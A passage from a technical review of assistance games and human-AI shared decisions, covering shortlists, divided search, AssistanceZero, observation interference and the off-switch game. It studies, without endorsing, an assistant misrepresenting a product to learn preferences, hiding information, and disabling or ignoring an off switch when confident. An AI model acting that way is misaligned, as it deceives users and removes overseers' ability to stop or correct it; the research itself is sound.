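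Straitouri and colleagues therefore also use a weaker assumption that experiments can check, namely that people are on average at least as likely to find the right answer in a shorter list that contains it as in a longer one. This gives a range for the harm instead of a single figure. The lower end is still 4%, and the upper end adds the cases in which people were wrong alone although the list would have contained the right answer. If these were 25% of cases, the harm could be anywhere from 4% to 29%, which is too wide a range to reassure a doctor.

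The designer can set a limit on harm and use only lists long enough to stay below it. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies of people, so the lists that lead people to the most right answers overall may also exclude too many right answers that people would have found by themselves.

This idea adapts well to tacit goals. An assistant could let the traveller plan freely at first while privately drawing up the lists it would have shown. If those lists would often have excluded places that the traveller chose and was still glad of a week later, the assistant is not ready to restrict the options. The check would still miss places that the traveller never discovered.

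### Why a shortlist can beat both sides

The assistant's scores in the example were the same every time, with the same errors. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies a different case, in which an algorithm and a person agree on what would be best but both make random mistakes in judging it.

The aim is to pick the best of n items. The algorithm ranks all of them and shows the person its top k, and the person takes the one that is highest in their own ranking. If k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and if k = n the person does.

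To describe the mistakes, Donahue and colleagues mainly use the *Mallows model*, in which

P(ranking) is proportional to exp(−φ · number of pairs in the wrong order)

A larger φ means greater accuracy. With three items and φ = 1, a ranking is completely correct 49% of the time and has the best item first 66.5% of the time.

Suppose the person and the algorithm both have φ = 1, their mistakes are independent, and the algorithm shows the person its top two items. The best item is among them 91.0% of the time. When it is, the person prefers it to the other item 76.1% of the time. So together they pick the best item 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for either alone. The algorithm often removes an item the person would have wrongly chosen, and the person can still pick the best item when the algorithm ranks it second.

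Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always helps when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, however many items there are. Their proof counts as a success any case in which the algorithm alone would have picked the wrong item but the pair picks the best one. Swapping the best item with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns that success into a failure, where the algorithm alone would be right and the pair wrong. This matches each success with exactly one failure, so the pair does better overall if the successes are more probable.

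The swap corrects exactly one pair in the algorithm's ranking, which makes that ranking more probable. But it adds at least one wrong pair to the person's ranking, which makes that ranking less probable by at least as much. Each success is therefore at least as probable as the matching failure, and some are more probable. This argument works only if the shortlist contains exactly two items, because with a longer one the swap could correct more than one pair in the algorithm's ranking.

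### Who should choose last

When one side is more accurate, it matters which side makes the final choice. Suppose there are three items and a shortlist of two. Working alone, the side with φ = 1.3 would find the best item 74.2% of the time, and the side with φ = 1 would find it 66.5% of the time.

| Who makes the final choice | Pair finds the best item | More accurate side alone |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate side | 74.3% | 74.2% |
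| The less accurate side | 71.4% | 74.2% |

The more accurate side should therefore choose last. Accuracy matters more when picking from the shortlist than when drawing it up, because the shortlist usually includes the best item anyway. The inequality in Donahue and colleagues' printed lemma is reversed, but their proof and their formula for the pair's accuracy both support this conclusion.

The difference affects how accurate a partner must be to help. An algorithm with 66.5% accuracy can draw up a useful shortlist for a person whose accuracy is as high as about 74.5%. But a person with the same accuracy as that algorithm can improve on another algorithm's own choice only if that other algorithm's accuracy is about 70.4% or lower.

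The wildfire result seems to contradict this, since the AI played far better than people and still gained from leaving them a choice. One likely reason for the difference is that the wildfire game could narrow the options to a single tile. Donahue and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, always shows the same number of items, so the person can make a mistake even when one item is clearly the best.

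A traveller with a tacit goal often judges the options more accurately than the algorithm does, which favours leaving the final choice to the traveller. But Donahue and colleagues' model cannot show how badly a shortlist fails when the algorithm has misunderstood the goal, because it assumes the algorithm makes random errors around the true order. They leave algorithms with a systematic bias to later work.

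Their formula still gives a rough idea of the problem's size. Suppose the ranking the algorithm aims for puts the traveller's favourite last of three, and φ is again 1. The shortlist of two then leaves out the favourite 66.5% of the time. The pair can therefore succeed at most 33.5% of the time, however well the traveller chooses, while the traveller alone would succeed 66.5% of the time.

### When the order of the list influences the person

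So far, the person has formed their own ranking and ignored the algorithm's. In practice, people who see a ranked list may be drawn towards the item at the top, which is a form of *anchoring*. Donahue and colleagues model this by measuring the person's ranking partly against the true order and partly against the algorithm's:

distance = (1 − w) · pairs that differ from the true order + w · pairs that differ from the algorithm's order

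At w = 0 the person ignores the algorithm's order. At w = 1 they treat it as the truth and still make random mistakes in following it. With three items, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both sides, their model gives these results:

| Anchoring (w) | Pair finds the best item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

Either side alone would find it 66.5% of the time, so in this case even an anchoring weight of 0.25 cancels the benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored person always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the two are. This is because the person adds mistakes but no new information.

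In simulations with five items, the person and the algorithm together could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. Stronger anchoring favoured shorter lists, and sometimes it was best to let the algorithm choose by itself. The pattern was the same under a second model of human error, in which the person and the algorithm each have noisy estimates of the true values.

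The conclusion that a strongly anchored person should leave the choice to the algorithm makes sense only if the algorithm knows the goal. If the goal is tacit, reducing the anchoring would be better. The assistant could show the options in random order or ask the traveller what they have in mind before showing any list. The wildfire game may have reduced anchoring in a similar way, because it marked the available tiles without showing how the AI ranked them. Random order would not help if the person and the algorithm make the same mistakes for another reason, such as relying on the same guidebook.

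### Planning for the other half of the decision

Dividing a decision also restricts the person's options. If the assistant chooses the district and the traveller chooses a sight there, the assistant in effect removes every sight in the other districts. It therefore needs to predict which sight the traveller would choose in each district.

| District | Best sight | Other sight | Chance that the traveller picks the best | Expected value |
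|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | Chapel, worth 10 | Cathedral, worth 4 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Harbour | Ship museum, worth 8 | Pier, worth 3 | 90% | 7.5 |

A *greedy* assistant looks for the best combination, so it chooses the old town for its chapel. But most travellers overlook the chapel and go to the cathedral, so an assistant that plans for the traveller's reply chooses the harbour instead. The old town is better only if the traveller would find the chapel more than 58% of the time.

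Khoshvishkaie and colleagues compare this kind of teamwork to Hand and Brain chess, in which one player names a piece and a partner decides where to move it. Naming the piece with the best move is a mistake if the partner will not see that move.

In one task, an assistant and a person search for the highest point of an unknown landscape with three peaks. In each of 20 rounds, the assistant picks the first coordinate, the person sees it and picks the second, and both learn the height at that point. The team's score is the greatest height it has found so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. They cannot talk to each other, and each may start with a few measurements the other has not seen.

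The assistant's user model has two main parts. One describes how much the person learns from each new measurement:

new belief = α · old belief + (1 − α) · belief after a full Bayesian update

Suppose the person expects a height of 40 somewhere and a full update would raise this to 80. With α = 0.1 their new estimate is 76, and with α = 0.6 it is only 56. A larger α therefore means a more conservative person, whose new estimate stays closer to the old one.

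The other part describes how the person chooses. They add an uncertainty bonus to each point's expected height. The bonus is the height's standard deviation times an exploration weight. For example, one point might have an expected height of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and another an expected height of 55 with a standard deviation of 20. With a weight of 0.2, the person prefers the first point by 61 to 59. With a weight of 0.7, they prefer the second by 69 to 63.5.

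The assistant learns α and the exploration weight from the person's choices. It then simulates possible futures, as De Peuter and Kaski's advising assistant does, and chooses the coordinate with the best expected results. Its reward has one term for how promising the point will be after the person's predicted reply and another for how promising the best replies look according to the assistant's own knowledge. The second term protects the team when the user model is still poor.

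### How well the divided search worked

Khoshvishkaie and colleagues tested the assistant only with simulated people, who followed the same kind of user model that the assistant used. The average final scores were:

| Simulated person | Assistant plans for the reply | Greedy assistant | Assistant picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, explores little | 77.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| α = 0.6, explores little | 76.2 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
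| α = 0.1, explores a lot | 79.3 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| α = 0.6, explores a lot | 73.5 | 67.5 | 58.7 |

A single agent that controlled both coordinates and had both sides' starting measurements scored 88.9, and choosing both coordinates at random scored 52.3. Planning for the person's reply therefore recovered only part of what the team lost by dividing the decision. The results varied widely, with standard deviations mostly between 20 and 25 points, several times larger than the advantage over the greedy assistant. The study also used only three landscapes.

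The greedy assistant did better in the early rounds. It used its starting measurements to lead the team quickly to a nearby peak, then stayed there while the planning assistant found higher ones. The greedy assistant might be the better partner in a decision with only three or four rounds.

Khoshvishkaie and colleagues conclude that planning helps most with conservative people, but their equation and results do not support this. They describe a person with α = 0.1 as conservative, but in their equation such a person updates almost fully. If the equation is right, the conservative people are those with α = 0.6. Planning added 6.8 and 6.0 points over the greedy assistant for these people, and 6.5 and 9.8 points for people with α = 0.1, so the gain was larger on average for people who learn readily from new measurements. The conclusion would hold only if the simulation used α in the opposite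 way to the equation. In either case, the results vary so much that the difference may be due to chance.

The assistant could rely less on its predictions when the person had a high exploration weight, because someone who tries many different things is harder to predict. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also tested a version that considered only the predicted reply and ignored the assistant's own view of the best replies. It did slightly better than the full version with people who explored little, scoring 79.6 and 77.6. It did worse with people who explored a lot, and its score of 66.6 for those with α = 0.6 was below the greedy assistant's.

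Planning also failed to help when neither side had any measurements at the start. The greedy assistant scored 72.1 and the planning assistant 69.5. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest that the assistant knew so little about the landscape at first that planning the early rounds achieved nothing. This case is the closest to a traveller and an assistant who both arrive in a new city without knowing what the traveller will enjoy.

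More knowledge did not always lead to better scores. The team scored 74.0 to 76.3 when the assistant began with measurements near the highest peak, and 79.0 to 82.1 when it began with measurements near a lower peak. The greedy assistant showed the same odd pattern. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues do not explain it, which is another reason to be careful with the exact figures.

The assistant that found the best points taught people less about the landscape than one that chose at random. At the end of the search, people were least uncertain about the height of the highest point with the random assistant, more uncertain with the planning assistant, and most uncertain with the greedy one. This matters for a traveller who is still forming a goal and needs to see a variety of places to find out what they like. An assistant that always leads them somewhere promising may give them better days but teach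 them less about their own taste.

The method is not yet practical for real people, since the assistant needs about a minute to plan each choice.

### When only the person can judge the result

In this search, the person and the assistant both learn the height after every round. But when the goal is tacit, only the person can tell how good a result is. The assistant sees what the traveller chose in the harbour but not how much they enjoyed it.

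This creates a problem that better planning cannot solve. Under the noisy choice rule, a person's choice depends only on the differences in value between the available options. If the traveller's dislike of a district lowered the value of all its sights by the same amount, they would still choose among those sights in the same way. Their choices within a district therefore show which sights they prefer, but not whether they wanted to be in that district.

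In the example, suppose the traveller gets seasick at the sight of boats, which lowers the value of both harbour sights by 6. The ship museum is now worth 2 and the pier −3, so the harbour is worth 1.5 on average, while the old town is still worth 5.2. At the harbour, the traveller still picks the ship museum 90% of the time. An assistant that learned only from these choices could send them to the harbour every day without noticing its mistake, because the choices don't show how the harbour compares with the old town, which the assistant needs to know for its half of the decision.

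The assistant can partly get around this by assuming that tastes carry over. But in this example, inferring that someone who chooses a ship museum likes ships, and therefore harbours, would make the mistake worse. Choices that span both sides of the division provide more reliable evidence. The traveller could rate each day as a whole, or occasionally choose between a sight in the old town and one in the harbour.

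Restricted option sets have an advantage here because a list can include sights from several districts, so each choice is also evidence about the districts. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues contrast their task with the molecular design study by Sundin and colleagues, in which only one side knows how good a result is. In that study, the chemist judged complete molecules rather than one part of the design.

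If a decision has to be divided, the assistant should preferably take the part whose value it can measure. In the day trip, the traveller can choose the sights and the assistant can put them in the order with the shortest walk. Even this division may violate a tacit constraint. A traveller who wants to see the view from the tower at sunset will not want to arrive at noon. The assistant will learn of this preference only if the traveller can change the order as well as the sights.

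## Assistants that act while still uncertain of the goal

A fixed division of the work can leave an assistant idle. If the traveller chooses the sights and the assistant puts them in order, the assistant must wait for the traveller to choose, even when it could guess what comes next. In tasks such as building a house or cooking a meal, either the person or the assistant could do almost any step, so the assistant has to decide when it knows enough about the goal to act.

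### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game for two players, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players act and both are scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The game consists of

M = (S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ)

S, T and γ are the states, transition rule and discount, as in the day trip. A_H and A_R are the actions available to the person and the assistant. Θ is the set of possible goals, and θ now stands for the person's actual goal. P₀, which both players know, gives the probability of each starting state and goal. At each step, the players see each other's actions and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The assistant's only aim is to maximise the person's reward, so a robot that notices how much someone wants coffee in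 the morning should make them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

In a simplified version of the original paper's example, a person needs either paperclips or staples, and each item of the right kind is worth 1. The assistant can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It can also ask the person, which takes effort worth 20, or wait until the person has made something, which loses 10 through delay.

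| The assistant's choice | Both goals equally likely | Paperclips 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Make 90 paperclips | 45 | 81 |
| Make 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| Ask, then make 90 of the right kind | 70 | 70 |
| Wait and watch, then make 90 of the right kind | 80 | 80 |

When the goals are equally likely, the assistant should wait. If the person is busy elsewhere and won't make anything, it should ask. If it can do neither, it should make 50 of each, because half of that work will be useful whichever goal the person has. Once paperclips are 90% likely to be the goal, it should make them. These choices all follow from maximising a reward the assistant is unsure of, so nobody has to program them as separate rules.

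An assistant can also learn the person's goal by acting and being corrected. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes an assistance game for language models in which the user can correct the assistant after it acts. If correcting a wrong start on paperclips loses 30, starting at once is worth 75 when the goals are equally likely and 87 when paperclips are 90% likely, which is better than asking in both cases. In a test with ambiguous questions and a small language model, the paper's method was the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when simulated users could correct its answers.

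### Learning first and acting later

The main alternative is to learn a reward function first and then optimise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this as a special case, with a *learning phase* in which the person demonstrates and a *deployment phase* in which the assistant works alone. They prove that during deployment the assistant should act as if the average of its remaining possible reward functions were the true one. It has no later chance to ask or watch, so if it still considers paperclips and staples equally likely to be what the person wants, it would make 50 of each.

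A longer learning phase would help, but the assistant still could not focus its learning on what the task turns out to require, a weakness that De Peuter and Kaski point out. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues, compares learning first with learning during the work. Combining the phases requires a much harder calculation, because the assistant has to plan for what it might learn later.

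### Shared autonomy

Roboticists were already working on a version of this problem, called *shared autonomy*. For example, when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the assistant treats the commands as evidence of what the person is reaching for. It then moves the arm in a way that may differ from the literal command.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings the hand about 9.6 cm closer to both. Moving 10 cm towards the left cup brings it 10 cm closer to that cup but only 8.5 cm closer to the other. Moving straight ahead is the better of these two movements until the left cup is about 74% likely to be the goal, so the assistant can help well before it is clear which cup the person wants.

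Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell used this kind of reasoning in 2015. Their method, *hindsight optimisation*, scores each movement under every possible goal as if the assistant were about to learn the true one, then averages the scores. This makes planning much faster, but the assistant never moves just to learn more about the goal, because the calculation treats its uncertainty as about to disappear. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a neural network to assist without a list of possible goals. Their assistant takes the action closest to the person's command among those it rates highly enough, so the person keeps more control than if it always took its top-rated action.

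The joystick setting suits tacit goals in one respect, since the person never has to describe the goal. But reaching for a cup is a simple goal that the person knows and could easily name. They use the joystick because they have difficulty moving.

### Teaching through action

If the assistant learns from what the person does, the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal their goal, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) also points out. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that people act as they would alone.

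In the full version of the office example, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the assistant to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the assistant's.

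Someone who prefers staples should make one of each whenever

1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ)

which means whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit for those who prefer paperclips is 51/92, or about 0.554. A person who ignored the assistant would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to find the rewarding areas by itself. In expert demonstrations, the person went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The person also visited the second-best area in teaching demonstrations. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. It learned best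 when it expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would have led to the same path.

The assistance game can accommodate tacit goals because the person only has to act on θ, not state it. Its account of teaching fits them less well, because to teach well the person has to know how their goal differs from the others the assistant is considering. The person with θ = 0.49, for example, has to realise that they value the two items almost equally. A traveller who keeps choosing craft workshops without knowing why can still give the assistant evidence, but probably can't choose a visit for what it would teach the assistant. The model also keeps θ fixed, so it does not cover a goal that forms during the work.

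### Helping to build a house

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas early assistance games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Adding or removing a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses them 1.

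Some of the work is useful for almost any goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out. Decorations depend on details of the plan, so the assistant needs more evidence before it adds them.

The assistant combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method that De Peuter and Kaski's adviser uses. The network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The search samples the person's actions from these predictions and scores each step by averaging the reward over the predicted goals, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's planner samples one possible goal for each simulation. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the true goals, the person's actions and the total reward.

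If the network assigns a 70% probability to a stone block belonging in a position, placing one there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A mistake does little harm in this game because removing the wrong block earns back the lost point.

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared this method with PPO, a standard way of training by trial and error without explicit planning. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but not when it had to infer it. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Changes to the reward and the training objective helped a little. One rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

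| Simulated builder's assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated builder behind these results imitated people. To make a better one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight user models. After three minutes of building alone, real people had completed 25% of a house. Models trained only to maximise reward had completed about 80%, and models that only imitated people 8 to 10%. Models that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people, at 25 to 26%, and generally produced the best assistants. An assistant that relies on a model of a near-perfect builder misinterprets pauses and misplaced blocks.

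Laidlaw and colleagues used a builder of the combined kind to compare AssistanceZero with methods modelled on the training of language models. They trained one assistant to predict the builder's next actions, as code-completion tools predict what a programmer will type, and then to imitate an expert human assistant. This assistant reduced the builder's actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The researchers did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual next step for language models, because a single movement is hard to rate in isolation.

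Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

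This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but the goals were not tacit in the full sense. The assistant could not see the plan, but the person could see all of it, as a transparent blueprint laid over the building site. Every correction moved the house towards a design that already existed. Someone designing their own house might add a wall, dislike it and take it down. An assistant trained on people following a blueprint could treat the wall as evidence of a settled plan and extend it before the person had made up their mind. The study also measured how much effort people saved, but not whether they liked the finished house.

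### One action as a complete lesson

Working out how two players should best anticipate each other usually takes a lot of computation. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games in which one round of this reasoning is enough. They use the same shortcut as hindsight optimisation, planning as if the goal will be known after the next step, and show when this assumption is correct.

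In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially assigns shape A a probability of 0.2, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side.

A *literal* robot assumes that people act as they would alone. Someone who wants A would always choose the side, while someone who wants B would choose it half the time. The probability of A therefore rises only to

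0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still thinks B is more likely, puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting the first block on top would not have helped the person either, because A has no block there. Whenever the starting probability of A is below one third, the person cannot get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on what the robot can learn an *inference ceiling*.

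A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person has anticipated a literal robot's response. Starting on top only makes sense for B, so someone who wants B can remove all doubt by starting there. If they started at the side, a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes would be more likely to add the wrong block. With the robot's reliability parameter β set to 1, starting on top is worth 1.76 to someone who wants B, and starting at the side is worth 1.32. For someone who wants A, the top is worth −0.24 and the side 0.68. A pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B.

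This reading works only if people choose reliably. If the person's β is 5, the probability of A after a block at the side rises to 0.71, which is enough for the robot to build A, but if β is 1, the probability reaches only 0.31.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round gives the best possible joint strategy under three conditions. People must be almost perfectly rational, no two goals can share a best teaching action, and teaching must not reduce the reward the pair could achieve if the robot knew the goal. Their algorithm checks the last two conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions on each side.

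The conditions are restrictive. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than actions. The Minecraft task doesn't meet this requirement, because it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and just over 20,000 actions. The full office example doesn't meet the conditions either, because some people have to give up a little reward to teach. The paper's experiments are calculations for the two block shapes under different starting probabilities and levels of reliability, with no human participants.

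### When the assistant misjudges the person

Assistance games make strong assumptions about what the two sides know about each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a version where the prior over the person's tastes and the size of their errors are common knowledge. In practice, an assistant has to estimate both. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, nothing the person does can raise it. For example, an assistant trained only on houses would probably misread someone building a ship.

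The block example shows how much the user model matters. Suppose 20% of people want A, 80% want B, and everyone chooses reliably. The robot would complete the right shape this often:

| Robot | People act as they would alone | People act to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who are not teaching, because half of those who want B start at the side and get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when its user model is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control, which is what they mean by *corrigible*. A person who learns how the pragmatic robot works can always get the shape they want, while someone who wants A can never get it from the literal robot. This argument is good for a tool people use every day but weak for a first encounter, when they haven't yet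 learned how it works.

Another reply is to learn the user model from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* treats the list of goals differently, by letting a language model revise the interpretations it has proposed as the conversation goes on. The assistant's user model also differed from the one that generated the simulated users' answers. In a cooking simulation, users had hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of its own user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a system specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples it satisfied about 50%. The assistant had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so the result is little evidence of how well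 it would learn during the work.

These replies reduce the assistant's dependence on a perfect model of the person but don't eliminate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that their best strategies assume both players follow an agreed plan, which nobody can program a person to do.

### The cost of computation

Planning for two players who each have private information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game is easier, because the only private information is the person's goal. The assistant needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over goals. But at each step, a planner still has to choose an action for the person under every possible goal at once. With 5 actions and 10 goals, that makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 10 million.

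*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows the goal to avoid searching through all these combinations. This makes the problem exponentially smaller without losing the best solution. The method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. Even so, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider the calculation too slow for a robot to do while it works.

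AssistanceZero does most of its calculation during training. Once trained, the network did as well without the search as with it, completing 80.2% of the house compared with 79.8%, so the assistant could respond without simulating the future at each step. But the network is trained for one kind of task, and a new task would need new training and a new user model. The language-model assistant needs no such training, but it considers only one question or correction ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer would be useful only when combined with the answer to another.

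### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

An assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person often has no reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that installs a program which works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error report, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person should do nothing. With a report, they can run it only when the program works, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns error reporting on.

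But Emmons and colleagues also prove that the best assistant must sometimes *interfere* with what the person observes, by taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects would. In one example, the person wants to install a software package and sees a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, and it can only remove versions from the list, so it should remove the incompatible ones. If two of six available versions are compatible, a person who picks at random succeeds one time in three from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

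The assistant could instead explain which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, it never needs to interfere for this reason, but they add that real explanations take effort and that people may misunderstand them. They also argue that a person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because each missing version is one to avoid. Since this works only if the person knows the rule, an assistant that shortens lists should at least disclose how it does so.

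Human error can also be a reason for an assistant to interfere by withholding information. Suppose one of two settings is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so a reader expects that setting to be worth 4. A full manual also gives its exact value. Under the noisy choice rule with β = 1, people get 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they choose less carefully when they know that only 1 is at stake. The difference is small and depends on the choice rule, so this example is weak evidence that real assistants should withhold the details. The assistant could also provide the summary first and the manual on request.

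Emmons and colleagues explored the trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. The person knew one attribute of each product. The assistant knew another attribute of some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no information, hiding anything made the result worse. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself.

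The most troubling case for tacit goals is when the assistant interferes with a choice to learn what the person wants. For example, a person might be choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, but neither is. The assistant will have to make many such choices for them later, so it makes one computer look as if it were built for graphics processors and watches which one they pick. The assistant loses little now and learns something valuable for later, but it deceives the person about their options.

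Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if both sides can communicate freely, since the person can report the preference. Someone with a tacit goal may be unable to report it and may reveal it only by choosing. An honest alternative is for the assistant to say that the choice is hypothetical and ask which computer the person would pick if both kinds were available. People may answer a hypothetical question less carefully than they make a real choice, but they would know what the assistant was asking and why.

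## Rules for override, permission and handing control back

An assistant that acts while unsure of the goal will sometimes do the wrong thing, so the person needs a way to stop it. A stop button is useful only if the assistant leaves it working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when an assistant that maximises the person's reward has a reason to leave the button working.

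### When waiting for the person is better than acting

In the off-switch game, the assistant can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either permits the action or switches the assistant off.

Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which outcome will occur, but the assistant knows only the probabilities.

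| The assistant's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time | 4 |
| Wait for a person who errs 50% of the time | 1 |

If the person's error rate is e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting when e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for an error-free person is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

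The more confident the assistant is, the fewer errors it can tolerate from the person. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.05. An assistant that is certain of the goal has no reason to wait for anyone who might stop a good action. This can be the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an assistant that is certain of the wrong goal will also ignore an adult who tries to stop it.

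For an assistant whose belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

gain from waiting = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person permits the action, and a correction is a decision that goes against the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the person's permission depends closely on how good the action is. The second term is the loss corrections would cause if they were made at random. If the person makes no errors and the action's value has a mean of 2, waiting gains 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.17 when it is 2.

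In the simulations, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty, which might seem safer, did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because a very unsure assistant cannot tell which action is worth proposing.

The game suits tacit goals because the person only has to judge one proposal, not describe the goal. The off switch is also useful when the assistant knows the goal but lacks a fact, such as that the museum is closed. However, the person has to recognise a bad action before it happens, and someone may approve a floor plan but dislike the finished room. If e is high for this reason, under the rule the assistant acts without waiting, which gives the least control to people whose goals are least formed. It is better to lower e first, for instance by showing the person a model of the room or making a change they can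 undo.

The person's decision is also the only source of information about the goal in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### Whether to obey every order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best.

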